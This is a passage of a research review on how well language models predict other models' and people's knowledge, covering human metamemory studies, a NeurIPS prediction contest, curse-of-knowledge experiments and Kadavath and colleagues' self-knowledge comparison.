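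People predicted their own memory more accurately than the observers did, and the observers were more accurate than the judges. Observers could see whether someone gave a wrong answer or none at all, how long they took to give up, and how plausible a wrong answer was. Both the observers' predictions and people's predictions about themselves were related to these cues. Others can therefore see part of what goes into a feeling of knowing, but the observers' lower accuracy suggests that they were missing something.

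Tullis and Fraundorf (2017), in *Predicting others’ memory performance*, found the same advantage for judgments of learning, which are people's predictions about whether they will remember something they have just studied. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguish these judgments, which are about items the person can currently recall, from feelings of knowing, which are about items the person can't.

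In two experiments reported in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025), some participants wrote a cue for each word on a list to help other people remember it. Learners then studied the cue-word pairs and predicted their own recall. The second experiment added observers, who read the cues but hadn't written them. Cue writers and observers both predicted the learners' recall better than chance, but less accurately than the learners did. Both relied most on how strongly the cue and the word were associated, which anyone can judge by reading the pair.

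Writing the cues biased people's judgments. This looks like projection, since a cue that brings back a vivid memory for its writer may mean nothing to a learner. But the writers were about as accurate as the observers, so the bias can't have been the main problem. Tullis and Fraundorf conclude that outsiders do worse because they don't have access to how each person takes in and processes the material. This fits Tullis and Feder's finding that a lack of useful cues limits how well people can tell what others find easy or hard.

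These findings are consistent with the 1986 result. Tullis and Fraundorf compared people's judgments about themselves with other people's judgments about them, and Nelson and colleagues also found that outside opinions were less accurate than people's own. In 1986, a record of how other people had performed predicted the students' memory better than the students did. No observer in the later experiments used such a record.

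The 1986 study also used only questions that the student had just failed to answer, so the students couldn't use their most obvious cue, which is whether an answer comes to mind. This cue can make predictions much more accurate. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nelson and Dunlosky in which judgments of learning had a gamma of 0.38 when made straight after study and 0.90, or 95% of pairs in the right order, when made after a short delay. The usual explanation is that people who wait can find out whether they remember something by trying to recall it.

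If the 1986 students had ranked all the questions, including the ones they had answered correctly, their rankings would probably have been more accurate than the difficulty figures. Someone who has just answered a question correctly can usually do so again, and an average over other people doesn't include that information.

However, an outsider can get this information by watching. In a 1985 experiment by Vesonder and Voss, also described by Wei and colleagues, learners studied sentences and tried to recall them over several rounds. Listeners who heard these attempts predicted the learners' later recall about as well as the learners themselves did. Observers who heard only noise during the attempts predicted it less accurately. Participants could answer only yes or no, so the experiment may have missed a small remaining advantage for the learners. But it suggests that knowing how someone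 did on past attempts can make up for much of what an outsider lacks. This matters for whether one language model can predict what another knows as well as that model can itself, because a model's past answers are easy to collect.

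## How well do models judge other models when simply asked?

Vesonder and Voss's listeners relied on a learner's past attempts, but a language model may be able to say something useful about another model without seeing any of that model's answers, because its own training data includes announcements, score tables and reviews of earlier AI systems. The simplest test is to give the language model another system's name and ask how well that system will do.

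Shan and colleagues ran this test as part of their entry to a 2026 contest run by AIMS, a Stanford group, which gives the rules on its web page *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*. Entrants write a program that predicts, without running an AI system, whether the system will correctly answer each question in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The program makes its first predictions before receiving any of the system's graded answers, and revises them after receiving 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. Its final score is a weighted average of the Brier scores at these six stages.

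### Estimating a system's accuracy

Shan and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 what fraction of a benchmark's questions a particular system would answer correctly. The prompt gave the system's name, developer, release date and settings, along with up to eight sample questions. It also included eight worked examples from other benchmarks, each with a few questions, a system and that system's measured accuracy.

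One way to score the estimates is to take two systems and check whether the one with the higher estimate did better. Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each ordered 77–80% of 4,181 pairs correctly. Always picking the newer system would have been right 64% of the time. Most of the pairs come from benchmarks with many systems. If every benchmark counts equally, the models are right 71–75% of the time, and picking the newer system is right 63% of the time.

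Another way is to ask how many graded answers it would take to do as well. If a system has answered n randomly chosen questions and got k of them right, a simple estimate of its accuracy is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This estimate starts at 50% and moves towards the observed share as answers come in. With four answers, its root-mean-square error is exactly 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, whatever the system's true accuracy. Claude's error before seeing any answers was also about 17 points on 277 combinations of system and benchmark, so its estimate was about as accurate as one based on four graded answers. The 90% interval for this equivalent number of answers runs from zero to ten. The gain was modest, since guessing 50% every time had an error of 20 points. On 400 combinations from benchmarks that the researchers downloaded later, Claude's error was 13 points, compared with 25 for always guessing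 50%, which made its estimate equivalent to one based on eight graded answers.

The estimates are better for comparing systems. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the estimates explained 50–89% of the true differences in accuracy. This measure ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, and it accounts for the noise from testing each system on a limited number of questions.

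### What the name provides

Almost all of this knowledge comes from the system's name. In a larger comparison, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when the prompt gave only the name and five sample questions, and 82.0% when it gave the full description. When Shan and colleagues hid the name, developer and release date for 71 combinations, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.28, and the estimate was as informative as one graded answer instead of seven. The remaining correlation presumably came from the sample questions, which give some idea of how hard the benchmark is.

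A model's name can hint at its ability even to someone who has never heard of it, because a "mini" model is usually weaker than a "pro" one and version 5 is usually stronger than version 4. Shan and colleagues tested how far such clues go by fitting a regression to other systems' scores, using the words and numbers in the name, the developer and the release date. The regression ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly, about 7 percentage points fewer than Claude did from the name, so Claude must also be using information about individual systems.

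Models may judge other models partly by remembering published results. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) had GPT-5.5 predict a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt contained the real names and 4.7 points when it didn't. A statistical method that never uses names had an error of 4.6 points. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 recall scores it had seen in training. Recall could also have contributed to Shan and colleagues' main results, because all seven benchmarks and their systems are older than Opus 5.5's training cutoff of June 2026.

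Systems released after the cutoff are a better test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each predictor ordered a pair correctly than release date did. The two older predictors were tested on different benchmarks from the two newer ones, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Predictor | Systems older than its cutoff | Systems newer than its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16 | −7 |
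| GPT-4.1 | +14 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

The advantage shrinks in every row, but missing training data may not be the only reason. On the newer systems, the regression on names lost about as much accuracy as Opus did, which suggests that these systems are harder to order even without that problem. Opus was only 3 points better than the regression on them, which could be due to chance. Its lead over release date came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. Within either group, it did no better than release date.

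New benchmarks had a similar effect. On eight released after the cutoff, Opus's estimates explained 49% of the variance between systems, but release date alone explained 35%, and Opus's share of correctly ordered pairs was only 2 points higher than release date's. A predictor that is simply asked about another model seems to rely mainly on that model's reputation. This is a problem for developers who want to know what a model knows while they are still training it, because nobody has written about that model yet.

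### Adding a few graded answers

In the contest, Claude's estimate was only a starting point. Shan and colleagues first moved it a quarter of the way towards 50%, as a precaution against overconfidence. If q is Claude's estimate, the shrunken estimate is

m = 0.5 + 0.75 × (q − 0.5)

They then treated m as if it were the result of four graded answers. After n real answers, k of them correct, the prediction is

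(k + 4m) / (n + 4)

Suppose Claude expects a system to get 90% of the questions right. The shrunken estimate is 80%, which counts as 3.2 correct answers out of four. If the system then gets only one of its first three questions right, the prediction becomes (1 + 3.2)/(3 + 4), or 60%. The table continues the example.

| Graded answers | Correct | Share correct | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 80% |
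| 3 | 1 | 33% | 60% |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 65% |
| 31 | 17 | 55% | 58% |

Claude's estimate of a system's accuracy keeps a few unlucky early answers from skewing the prediction. In simulated runs of the contest, it lowered the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.221. In trial runs on the contest's hidden benchmarks, the score was 0.199, and the estimate helped in 33 of 39 cases. But after about seven answers, the predictor did almost equally well whether it started from 50%, Claude's estimate or the system's true accuracy.

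Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered the same contest without using a language model. Their method, described in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, started from average results on other benchmarks and gave that average the weight of two answers. On public data, the average was no better a starting point than 50%. Shan and colleagues also found that a system's average on other benchmarks was worth no graded answers. Benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a system's usual score barely helps predict its score on a new one. Such scores are still very good for ordering systems. On the systems released after Opus's cutoff, published scores from other benchmarks ordered 83% of pairs correctly, more than any language model did.

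The Brier score of Ergun and colleagues' predictor fell from 0.253 with no answers to 0.174 with 31. Most of the remaining error arises because the predictor gives every question on a benchmark the same probability, while the system gets some right and others wrong. To reduce that error, a predictor has to identify which questions the system is more likely to get right. By comparison, under their model, uncertainty about the system's overall accuracy adds at most 1/(4(n + 3)) to the expected score after n answers, which is about 0.007 when n is 31.

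### Stronger systems and harder questions

Claude was much worse at judging how hard questions were than how accurate systems were. Shan and colleagues had it rate how hard each question would be for a typical AI system, on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings explained only 7–42% of the differences between questions on four of five large benchmarks, while its estimates of systems' accuracy explained 69–91% of the differences between systems. In the simulated contest, the question ratings lowered the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.244, about a fifth of the improvement that came from the system estimate.

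People may not be much better at this. The correlation of 0.55 in Tullis and Feder's first experiment accounts for about 30% of the variation between questions. The comparison is rough because that experiment used trivia questions and human targets. Models have trouble with human targets too. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that all the language models it tested struggled to identify the hard questions on a reading and writing exam.

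One reason for the contrast is that the differences between systems are fairly simple. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models share. The first is general capability, which raises the expected score on every benchmark. The second reflects whether a model is relatively better at areas such as coding or at others such as competition mathematics. A rough estimate of a system's capability is therefore most of what a predictor needs to rank it. Claude's estimates contain more information than that, since adding them to a two-number model of each system cut the squared error by 42%, but the two-number model was weak and explained only 22% of the differences by itself.

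Public discussion is probably another reason. Thousands of people compare the latest models, but hardly anyone writes about how difficult an individual benchmark question is, so a predictor has to work that out from the question's wording.

Models seem to find it easier to predict another model's score on a whole benchmark than its performance on a single question. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 a description of a test, with the test's name removed, and asked what score GPT-4 or GPT-4o had obtained on it. The predictions correlated at 0.69 with the published scores from 2023–2024 and at 0.62 with those from 2025. They were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21–23 points for guessing the average score every time. Seven PhD students who made 140 of the same predictions were off by about 20 points, though the study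 was too small to show much about people in general.

Recall of published results can't easily explain GPT-5's performance here, because the model did about as well on 79 results that Park and colleagues collected as soon as the papers came out. GPT-5 apparently uses features of the task. When the researchers took 50 descriptions and changed only the number of answer options, the predicted score tended to fall as the number of options rose in all 50. Such cues can also mislead. Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, 34 came from relying too much on a random guesser's score, and 32 from underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps of reasoning.

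Part of the contrast may also come from the measure. The share explained depends on how much the systems differ, and it is easy to explain a large share of the differences when a benchmark's systems range from very weak to very strong. The comparison also covers only general difficulty, because Claude rated the questions for a typical system. Its ratings can't be used to tell whether it knows which questions are unusually hard or easy for a particular system, which is the pair term in the Rasch equation.

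### Why rare facts may be different

The language models were not far better at judging systems than at judging questions on one of the five benchmarks, the exception, which consists of fact-recall questions. Shan and colleagues list it as "ikp", so it is evidently the benchmark Li (2026) built in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate a model's size from how much it knows.

Li argues that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store a fact, such as the year a museum opened, in its parameters. Larger models have room for more facts. Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. Newer models had no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, while scores on reasoning tests rose quickly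 over the same period.

Which facts a model stores depends largely on how often they appear in its training text. Li couldn't observe that frequency directly and used substitutes. For 78 entities such as universities and bridges, English Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The benchmark also asks models to identify computer scientists. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%.

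This may be why questions about rare facts are easier to rank than others. A language model trained on much of the same text as the target probably has some sense of how famous a person or place is, whereas the wording of a mathematics problem gives no comparable clue. But fame isn't always enough. For the most prominent entities in Li's data, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, because most texts that mention a famous institution don't say when it began. A good predictor would also have to judge how often people state the particular fact.

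Li's selection of questions must also have made them easier to rank. Li used a ladder of six models, from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sorted the questions into seven tiers according to the first model on the ladder that could answer them. The resulting questions ranged very widely in difficulty, from facts that almost any model knows to facts that hardly any does. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. Ability and difficulty give the wrong forecast on those questions, so removing them shrinks the pair term.

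The gap could also have narrowed because models are harder to judge on this benchmark. Declining to answer counts as a failure, and models differ greatly in how often they decline. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one of the harder tiers, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. To predict the lower score, a predictor would have to account for how often the newer model declines as well as what it knows.

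### Labelling single questions

Developers can't use an estimate of the target's overall accuracy to label questions for abstention training, because the estimate is the same for every question. If Claude correctly estimated that a target would answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, a developer who followed the estimate would label all 1,000 as known, and about 400 labels would be wrong.

Ratings of question difficulty would help only slightly at the accuracy Shan and colleagues measured. Suppose the target's chance of success varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, about the same as the spread in Tullis and Feder's trivia questions. A constant prediction of 60% has a Brier score of 0.24, and knowing the exact chance for each question would lower it to about 0.18. Well-calibrated ratings that explain 7% to 42% of the variance in that chance would lower it only to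 between 0.236 and 0.214. Even this small gain assumes the target finds the same questions hard as other systems do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats a question's difficulty for people and a model's own success rate on it as separate things to predict, and the labels depend on the model's success rate.

Predicting single answers more accurately usually requires some of the target's past results. Researchers call a separate system that learns from such results an assessor. An assessor can predict a score from the question and the target's characteristics, without seeing the target's output (*What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, 2025). The idea dates from 2022. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an early application to language models, in which a small model identified almost half of a larger model's failures before anyone ran the larger one. Assessors now have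 their own benchmark, *PredictaBoard* (2025), which provides question-by-question results for many models.

Assessors' main weakness is that they tend to do poorly on kinds of questions they haven't seen. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, reduced this problem by having a language model rate each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, instead of giving a single difficulty rating. They then trained an assessor on these ratings and a target's results. For instance, if a target has reached level 2 on some ability and a question demands level 4, the assessor can predict that the target will fail. Across 15 target models, this approach predicted results on individual questions better than assessors that learned directly from the text, especially on new tasks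 and benchmarks. So a language model's ratings of questions can be quite useful when they are specific and are combined with the target's past results.

For questions about facts, a simpler method might work. Developers could ask a strong model to rank the facts by obscurity, test the target on a few at each level, and label everything beyond the point where it starts to fail as unknown. Li's results suggest that this would sort very famous and very obscure facts fairly well. The labels would be least reliable near the cutoff and for facts whose obscurity doesn't predict whether the target knows them. Li's ladder gives a rough idea of how common these exceptions are. Li regards the 15% of questions that fell out of order as ambiguous, but some may be facts that a smaller model happened to learn and a larger one didn't. A ranking by obscurity would mislabel these for at least one of the two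 models.

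## Do models assume that others know what they know?

When a strong model judges what a weaker one knows, it can usually answer the questions itself. If it assumes from this that the weaker model can too, it will overestimate what the weaker model knows. People make the same mistake, which is called the curse of knowledge.

### How to measure projection

Researchers could take questions on which the target gets the same result, such as those it gets wrong, and split them by whether the predictor knows the answer. If the predictor gives the target a better chance on the questions the predictor can answer, it may be projecting its own knowledge onto the target.

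However, models often find the same questions hard, which would also produce a gap. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), many models each judged whether they could answer a question. In all but one case, which was nearly a tie, the average of these judgments predicted a model's results better than the model's own judgments did.

To see how large a gap shared difficulty can produce, suppose that half the questions are easy, and that the predictor and the target each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly. Suppose also that among equally difficult questions, whether the predictor is right is unrelated to whether the target is right. Out of 100 questions, the target misses 40. On average, the predictor answers 15 of these correctly, including 4.5 easy ones, and misses the other 25, including only 0.5 easy ones. If the predictor estimated the target's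 chance of being right purely from difficulty, giving 90% for easy questions and 30% for hard ones, its estimates would average 48% on the 15 and 31% on the 25. That is a gap of 17 points, even though the predictor ignored whether it knew the answers itself.

A predictor that couldn't tell which questions were hard could base its estimates only on its own knowledge. Its best estimates would be 75% for questions it can answer and 37.5% for the rest, a gap of 37.5 points. The gap that shared difficulty justifies among the target's failures therefore depends on what other cues the predictor has.

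Using all the questions gives a clearer standard. In the example, the target answers 75% of the questions the predictor knows and 37.5% of the ones it doesn't. Over all 100 questions, the estimates of both predictors have exactly these averages. The same is true of any well-calibrated predictor that makes full use of its own knowledge, whatever other cues it has. Projection beyond what the evidence justifies would therefore show up as

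excess gap = (e₁ − e₀) − (t₁ − t₀)

Here e is the predictor's average estimate and t is the share of questions the target answers correctly. The subscript 1 stands for questions the predictor knows, and 0 for questions it doesn't.

A predictor can show a positive excess without projecting if it exaggerates the effect of difficulty. In the example, a predictor that gave 100% for easy questions and 10% for hard ones would show a gap of 56 points. A convincing test would therefore also have to change what the predictor knows.

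### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have made this comparison with a language model as the target. Xiao and colleagues came closest when they had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict each other's results from the question alone. But they compared the predictions' overall accuracy, and a predictor can be fairly accurate while still projecting. They also trained both models on the target's past results, which may have removed a bias that the models would show without that training.

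The experiment would take little compute. Researchers could ask two models about 1,000 factual questions, 30 times each, to establish what each model knows. They would then ask one model, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that the other would answer each question correctly. With that many questions, the standard error of the excess gap would be about three points.

In the second part, the researchers would put the correct answer into the predictor's prompt for a random half of the questions. The target never sees these answers, so its results don't change. A familiar answer might reasonably raise the predictor's estimate of the target's chance of success, and an obscure one might lower it, but for a well-calibrated predictor these changes cancel out. If the average estimate rose above the target's actual success rate, the predictor would be showing the same form of the curse of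 knowledge that Tullis and Feder found in students.

The researchers should also record how confident the predictor is in its own answers, since people seem to project what they believe they know onto others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 coding tasks, and every model overestimated its own success. A model that projected this overconfidence onto others would overestimate them even on questions it can't answer itself, so dividing the questions by whether it knows the answer would miss part of the effect.

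Even if a model gave similar estimates of its own knowledge and other models' knowledge, that wouldn't show that it assumes others know what it knows. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in to pushback, with their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". The two predicted the model's actual behaviour about equally well, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.28 respectively. The paper interprets this to mean that models rely on a general theory of AI assistants for both. If they judge knowledge the same way, they are treating themselves as a typical model rather than treating other models as copies of themselves.

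There is some direct evidence that models project their opinions onto others. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) report in *People will agree what I think* that popular models overestimate how many others share their beliefs. But a model can hold an opinion without knowing how common it is, and models could estimate others' factual knowledge quite differently.

### Stories about false beliefs

Other studies test whether models confuse their own knowledge with a story character's. In a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave OpenAI models the violin story that Birch and Bloom had used with people, and asked them for the probability that the character would look first in each container.

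GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look for her violin in the blue container, where she had left it, at about 100%. It did so whether or not the prompt included the violin's new location, so it showed no curse of knowledge. People in the original study put the chance at 59–71%, and knowing the new location raised their estimate that she would look there by 11 percentage points. Later replications suggest that the effect in people is smaller, so GPT-5 may differ from people more in its certainty than in its bias.

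Two older models did badly, but not because of the curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave blue only 12–35%, apparently because it answered where the violin could be instead of where the character would look. GPT-4o gave blue 43% when it wasn't told the violin's location and about 77% when it was, although the curse of knowledge should have made it less accurate when told.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would respond. GPT-5 overestimated how well people would do, expecting them to give blue 80–85%. In about half of its reasoning traces (the text it writes before answering), it cited research findings, apparently from simpler versions of the task with two containers. It evidently recognised this type of task, which makes its perfect score harder to interpret.

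Even on a completely new story, a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can estimate real knowledge. The story contains everything needed to work out what the character believes. She saw the violin go into the blue container and did not see it leave. A predictor has no comparable information about whether another model knows the year a bridge opened, so it has to estimate how often the fact appears in training data and how much of that data a model of that size retains.

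### Leaks in role-play

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studied models that have to act on what a character knows. In one scene, a character who doesn't speak Spanish hears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but the character should not be able to report it.

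Each of the 480 scenes has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs. Zhang measured how often a reply used the fact from its own scene and subtracted how often it used the fact from the twin. A model that guessed would score about zero. Across 11 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), this difference averaged 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech they couldn't hear.

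Most of these models stated the character's limits correctly when asked directly. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes, but the leak was still 68 points in the scenes they got right. Some replies contained both the correct limit and a leak, as when a character said it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned an envelope and the parking lot.

In further tests with four of the models, the character had to choose between two places to search. Changing the hidden fact from one place to the other moved the character's choices by 49–63 points. That shift is much larger than the 11-point effect in the violin story, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

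The models were mostly right about what the character knew but failed to use those estimates when writing the character's lines, so what Zhang calls a curse of knowledge isn't a case of misjudging what somebody else knows. One possible reason for the failure is that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader, so a model may continue the scene as an author who knows everything. When asked to write the line as the scene's author, the models leaked almost as much as they did in role-play (76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87 on the same prompts).

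Stronger models often avoid the problem. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene just listed the character's languages, but only 3 with more reasoning. Size alone doesn't explain this, since leaks rose from 14 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 83 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

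The result also depends on details unrelated to knowledge. Changing only the layout of the scene description raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points. The reliable fix was to remove everything the character couldn't observe from the prompt, which reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero. But a predictor can't remove facts stored in its own parameters.

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, also report a curse of knowledge. In a simulated home, a "leader" that could see the whole room guided a "follower" that could see two metres ahead. The leader saw the target object in 35% of trials, but the pair reached it in 17%. This is weak evidence, because one model played both roles in a shared conversation, and reaching an object is harder than seeing it. Even a single agent with full vision succeeded in only 16% of trials.

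### A teammate's ignorance and one's own

If models started from their own knowledge when judging others, they should be at least as good at recognising their own ignorance as someone else's. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested both in a game. Players watch others put objects into containers, and some players leave the room while the contents change. One player then earns a point for correctly naming what a container holds. Before that, the model can tell or ask a player something for a half-point penalty, or pass without a penalty.

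The model should therefore tell a teammate who has missed a change, but telling one who already knows wastes half a point. When the model has to answer, and the contents may have changed while it was outside, it should ask its teammate. If it was there throughout, it should pass. A model that always chose the same action would be right half the time.

Without reasoning first, a group of the more successful models chose the correct action in 89% of the scenarios about a teammate's knowledge and 53% of those about their own. Ten human volunteers did well on both. The gap also appeared when Ackerman simply asked who knew what. Six models were right 95% of the time about the teammate and 62% about themselves. With reasoning, some recent models reached human levels on both tasks.

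This is difficult to reconcile with projection, because a model that can't tell when it lacks information itself is unlikely to be using its view of itself to work out what its teammate lacks. The typical mistake is also the opposite of what the curse of knowledge would cause. Models often told teammates things the teammates already knew, whereas someone under the curse of knowledge would assume the teammate knew and keep quiet. The needless telling may just be a habit of volunteering information, since the models' stated judgments of what the teammate knew were nearly always right.

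But as in the violin story, the prompt contained everything the model needed. The test shows that models can track who saw what, but it does not show that they can tell which facts another model has learned.

### Estimating what students know

Studies of students come closer to that, because they compare models' estimates with students' actual results on real questions. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 steps from chemistry problems that ten students had worked through with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right.

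The students got about 36% of the steps right, but GPT-4.1 overestimated their success. Its estimates averaged 69% when given only what the student had just said, and 83% when also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback. It also barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.53 without the extra context and 0.57 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

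We would expect the increase with more context if GPT-4.1 were projecting its own knowledge, since the extra information presumably made the step easier for it to solve. But two other results are evidence against projection. When GPT-4.1 had to give a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability, it overestimated success by only 6 and 20 points, although a firm belief that students know chemistry should have affected both kinds of answer. WizardLM-2-7B, a much smaller model that presumably knows less chemistry, overestimated success by even more than GPT-4.1 when giving probabilities (45 and 55 points). General overconfidence in numerical estimates could explain much of the overestimation.

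*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had more than 20 models rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT (a US college admission test). The models saw the correct answers. The rank correlation between their ratings and how difficult the questions actually were for students averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT maths. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44, so greater ability didn't reliably help.

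The difficulty ratings were also too low and too similar to one another, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models overestimate students. That interpretation is less certain than the chemistry result, because a difficulty rating isn't a prediction of how many students will succeed.

Li and colleagues also compared each model's ratings with its own mistakes, which indirectly tests whether models project their knowledge onto students. If models judged difficulty by what they could answer themselves, they should have rated the questions they got wrong as harder. They barely did, with an average AUROC of 0.56, and 0.67 for GPT-5. But the models saw the correct answer before rating each question, like the students in the trivia experiments who had just read the answers. A model that projected this knowledge would rate every question as easy, which also fits the low, similar ratings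 the models gave. Collecting ratings without showing the answers would help show whether the models were projecting what they had just read.

The models' own results would have been a poor guide to what students find hard in any case. More than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. A model this different from a typical student has the same problem as the chemistry teacher who judges beginners by what she finds easy.

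### Telling a model to be a weak student

Li and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to tell models that they were weak students with low proficiency. The models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical exam fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and its score on SAT reading rose slightly.

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success with 631 maths questions from a US national assessment. They first asked models directly what percentage of students would answer each question correctly. The estimates were almost useless, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. They then described to the models what students at each of four skill levels can do, had them play classes of 300 students across those levels, and counted the correct answers. Combining three models from Google's Gemma family gave correlations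 of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues deliberately described a weak student only briefly and measured how far scores fell, whereas Acquaye and colleagues measured whether the simulated class found the right questions hard. A class can rank questions well by difficulty even if its scores are too high.

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are worse at maths simulate students better. Gemma-2-9b, which answered 72% of the questions correctly itself, simulated them better than Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 92%. This makes sense if a model has to find some questions hard in order to make realistic mistakes. But the pattern isn't consistent, because Qwen3-4b answered 93% correctly and still simulated students better than Llama-3-8b, which answered 81%.

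The simulations also have limits. On 150 questions from a British dataset, the correlation was only 0.31. On the US questions, the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' in 31–47% of cases, compared with 25–33% for picking one of the three or four wrong options at random. Even a simulation that ranks questions well seems to reveal little about what students misunderstand.

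### How the pattern compares with people

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher estimates for questions the judge can answer | Yes, partly justified | Not tested properly |
| Effect of knowing where the violin is | 11 points at first, less in replications | None for GPT-5 |
| Average overestimate of students | 9–12 points on trivia, after seeing the answers | 33–47 points for GPT-4.1's probabilities in chemistry, 6–20 for its yes-or-no predictions |
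| Correlation with real difficulty | About 0.5 on trivia | 0.28 on exams, near zero on school maths when asked directly |
| Instructions to allow for ignorance | Warnings don't reduce the bias | "Weak student" prompts barely lower scores, but stating a language barrier halves leaks |

The rows on students compare different questions, so they should not be used to rank people against models. Both tend to overestimate students. There is good evidence that knowing the answer contributes to this in people. For models, general overconfidence is at least as plausible an explanation, and nobody has separated the two.

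Students' estimates were clearly related to whether they could answer a question themselves, while the models' difficulty ratings had little relation to whether the models answered correctly. Models may therefore project their own knowledge onto others less than people do, but they may also be missing a useful cue.

That cue should be more useful when the target is another model, whose knowledge is probably more similar to the predictor's than a student's is. In the earlier example, with 90% and 30% success rates, a predictor that assumed the target knew exactly what it knew itself would be right on 70 questions out of 100. One that assumed the target knew everything would be right on 60, and one that went only by difficulty would be right on 80. Projection would cause 30 mistakes, half on questions that only the predictor knows and half on questions that only the target knows.

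## Does a model predict its own correct answers better than an outsider does?

A comparison between a model and an outsider is fair only if both predict the same target and learn from the same track record. This was not possible in the 1986 memory study, because the students could rely only on their feelings while the rival predictor used recorded results. It is easier with language models, because researchers can train two models on the same record and change only which one makes the predictions.

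### Two models with different training data

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), the probability of answering correctly that a model learns to estimate from the question alone, captured anything beyond the question's general difficulty. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. Each then learned to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly.

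The two models got many of the same test questions right, so the informative cases were the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

| | Only A was right | Only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave ratings about 6 points higher to the questions it could answer. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, the two models should have rated the same questions about equally, so it does contain something specific to the model. But each model had learned from its own record, and an outsider trained on that record might have picked up the same pattern.

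Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict both its own correct answers and the other model's. A and B predicted A's correct answers equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's correct answers, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. The results were similar on just the questions where the models differed.

One model may be a better predictor of everything, and one target may be easier to predict. Averaging over both models cancels these effects:

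self-advantage = ½(AA + BB) − ½(AB + BA)

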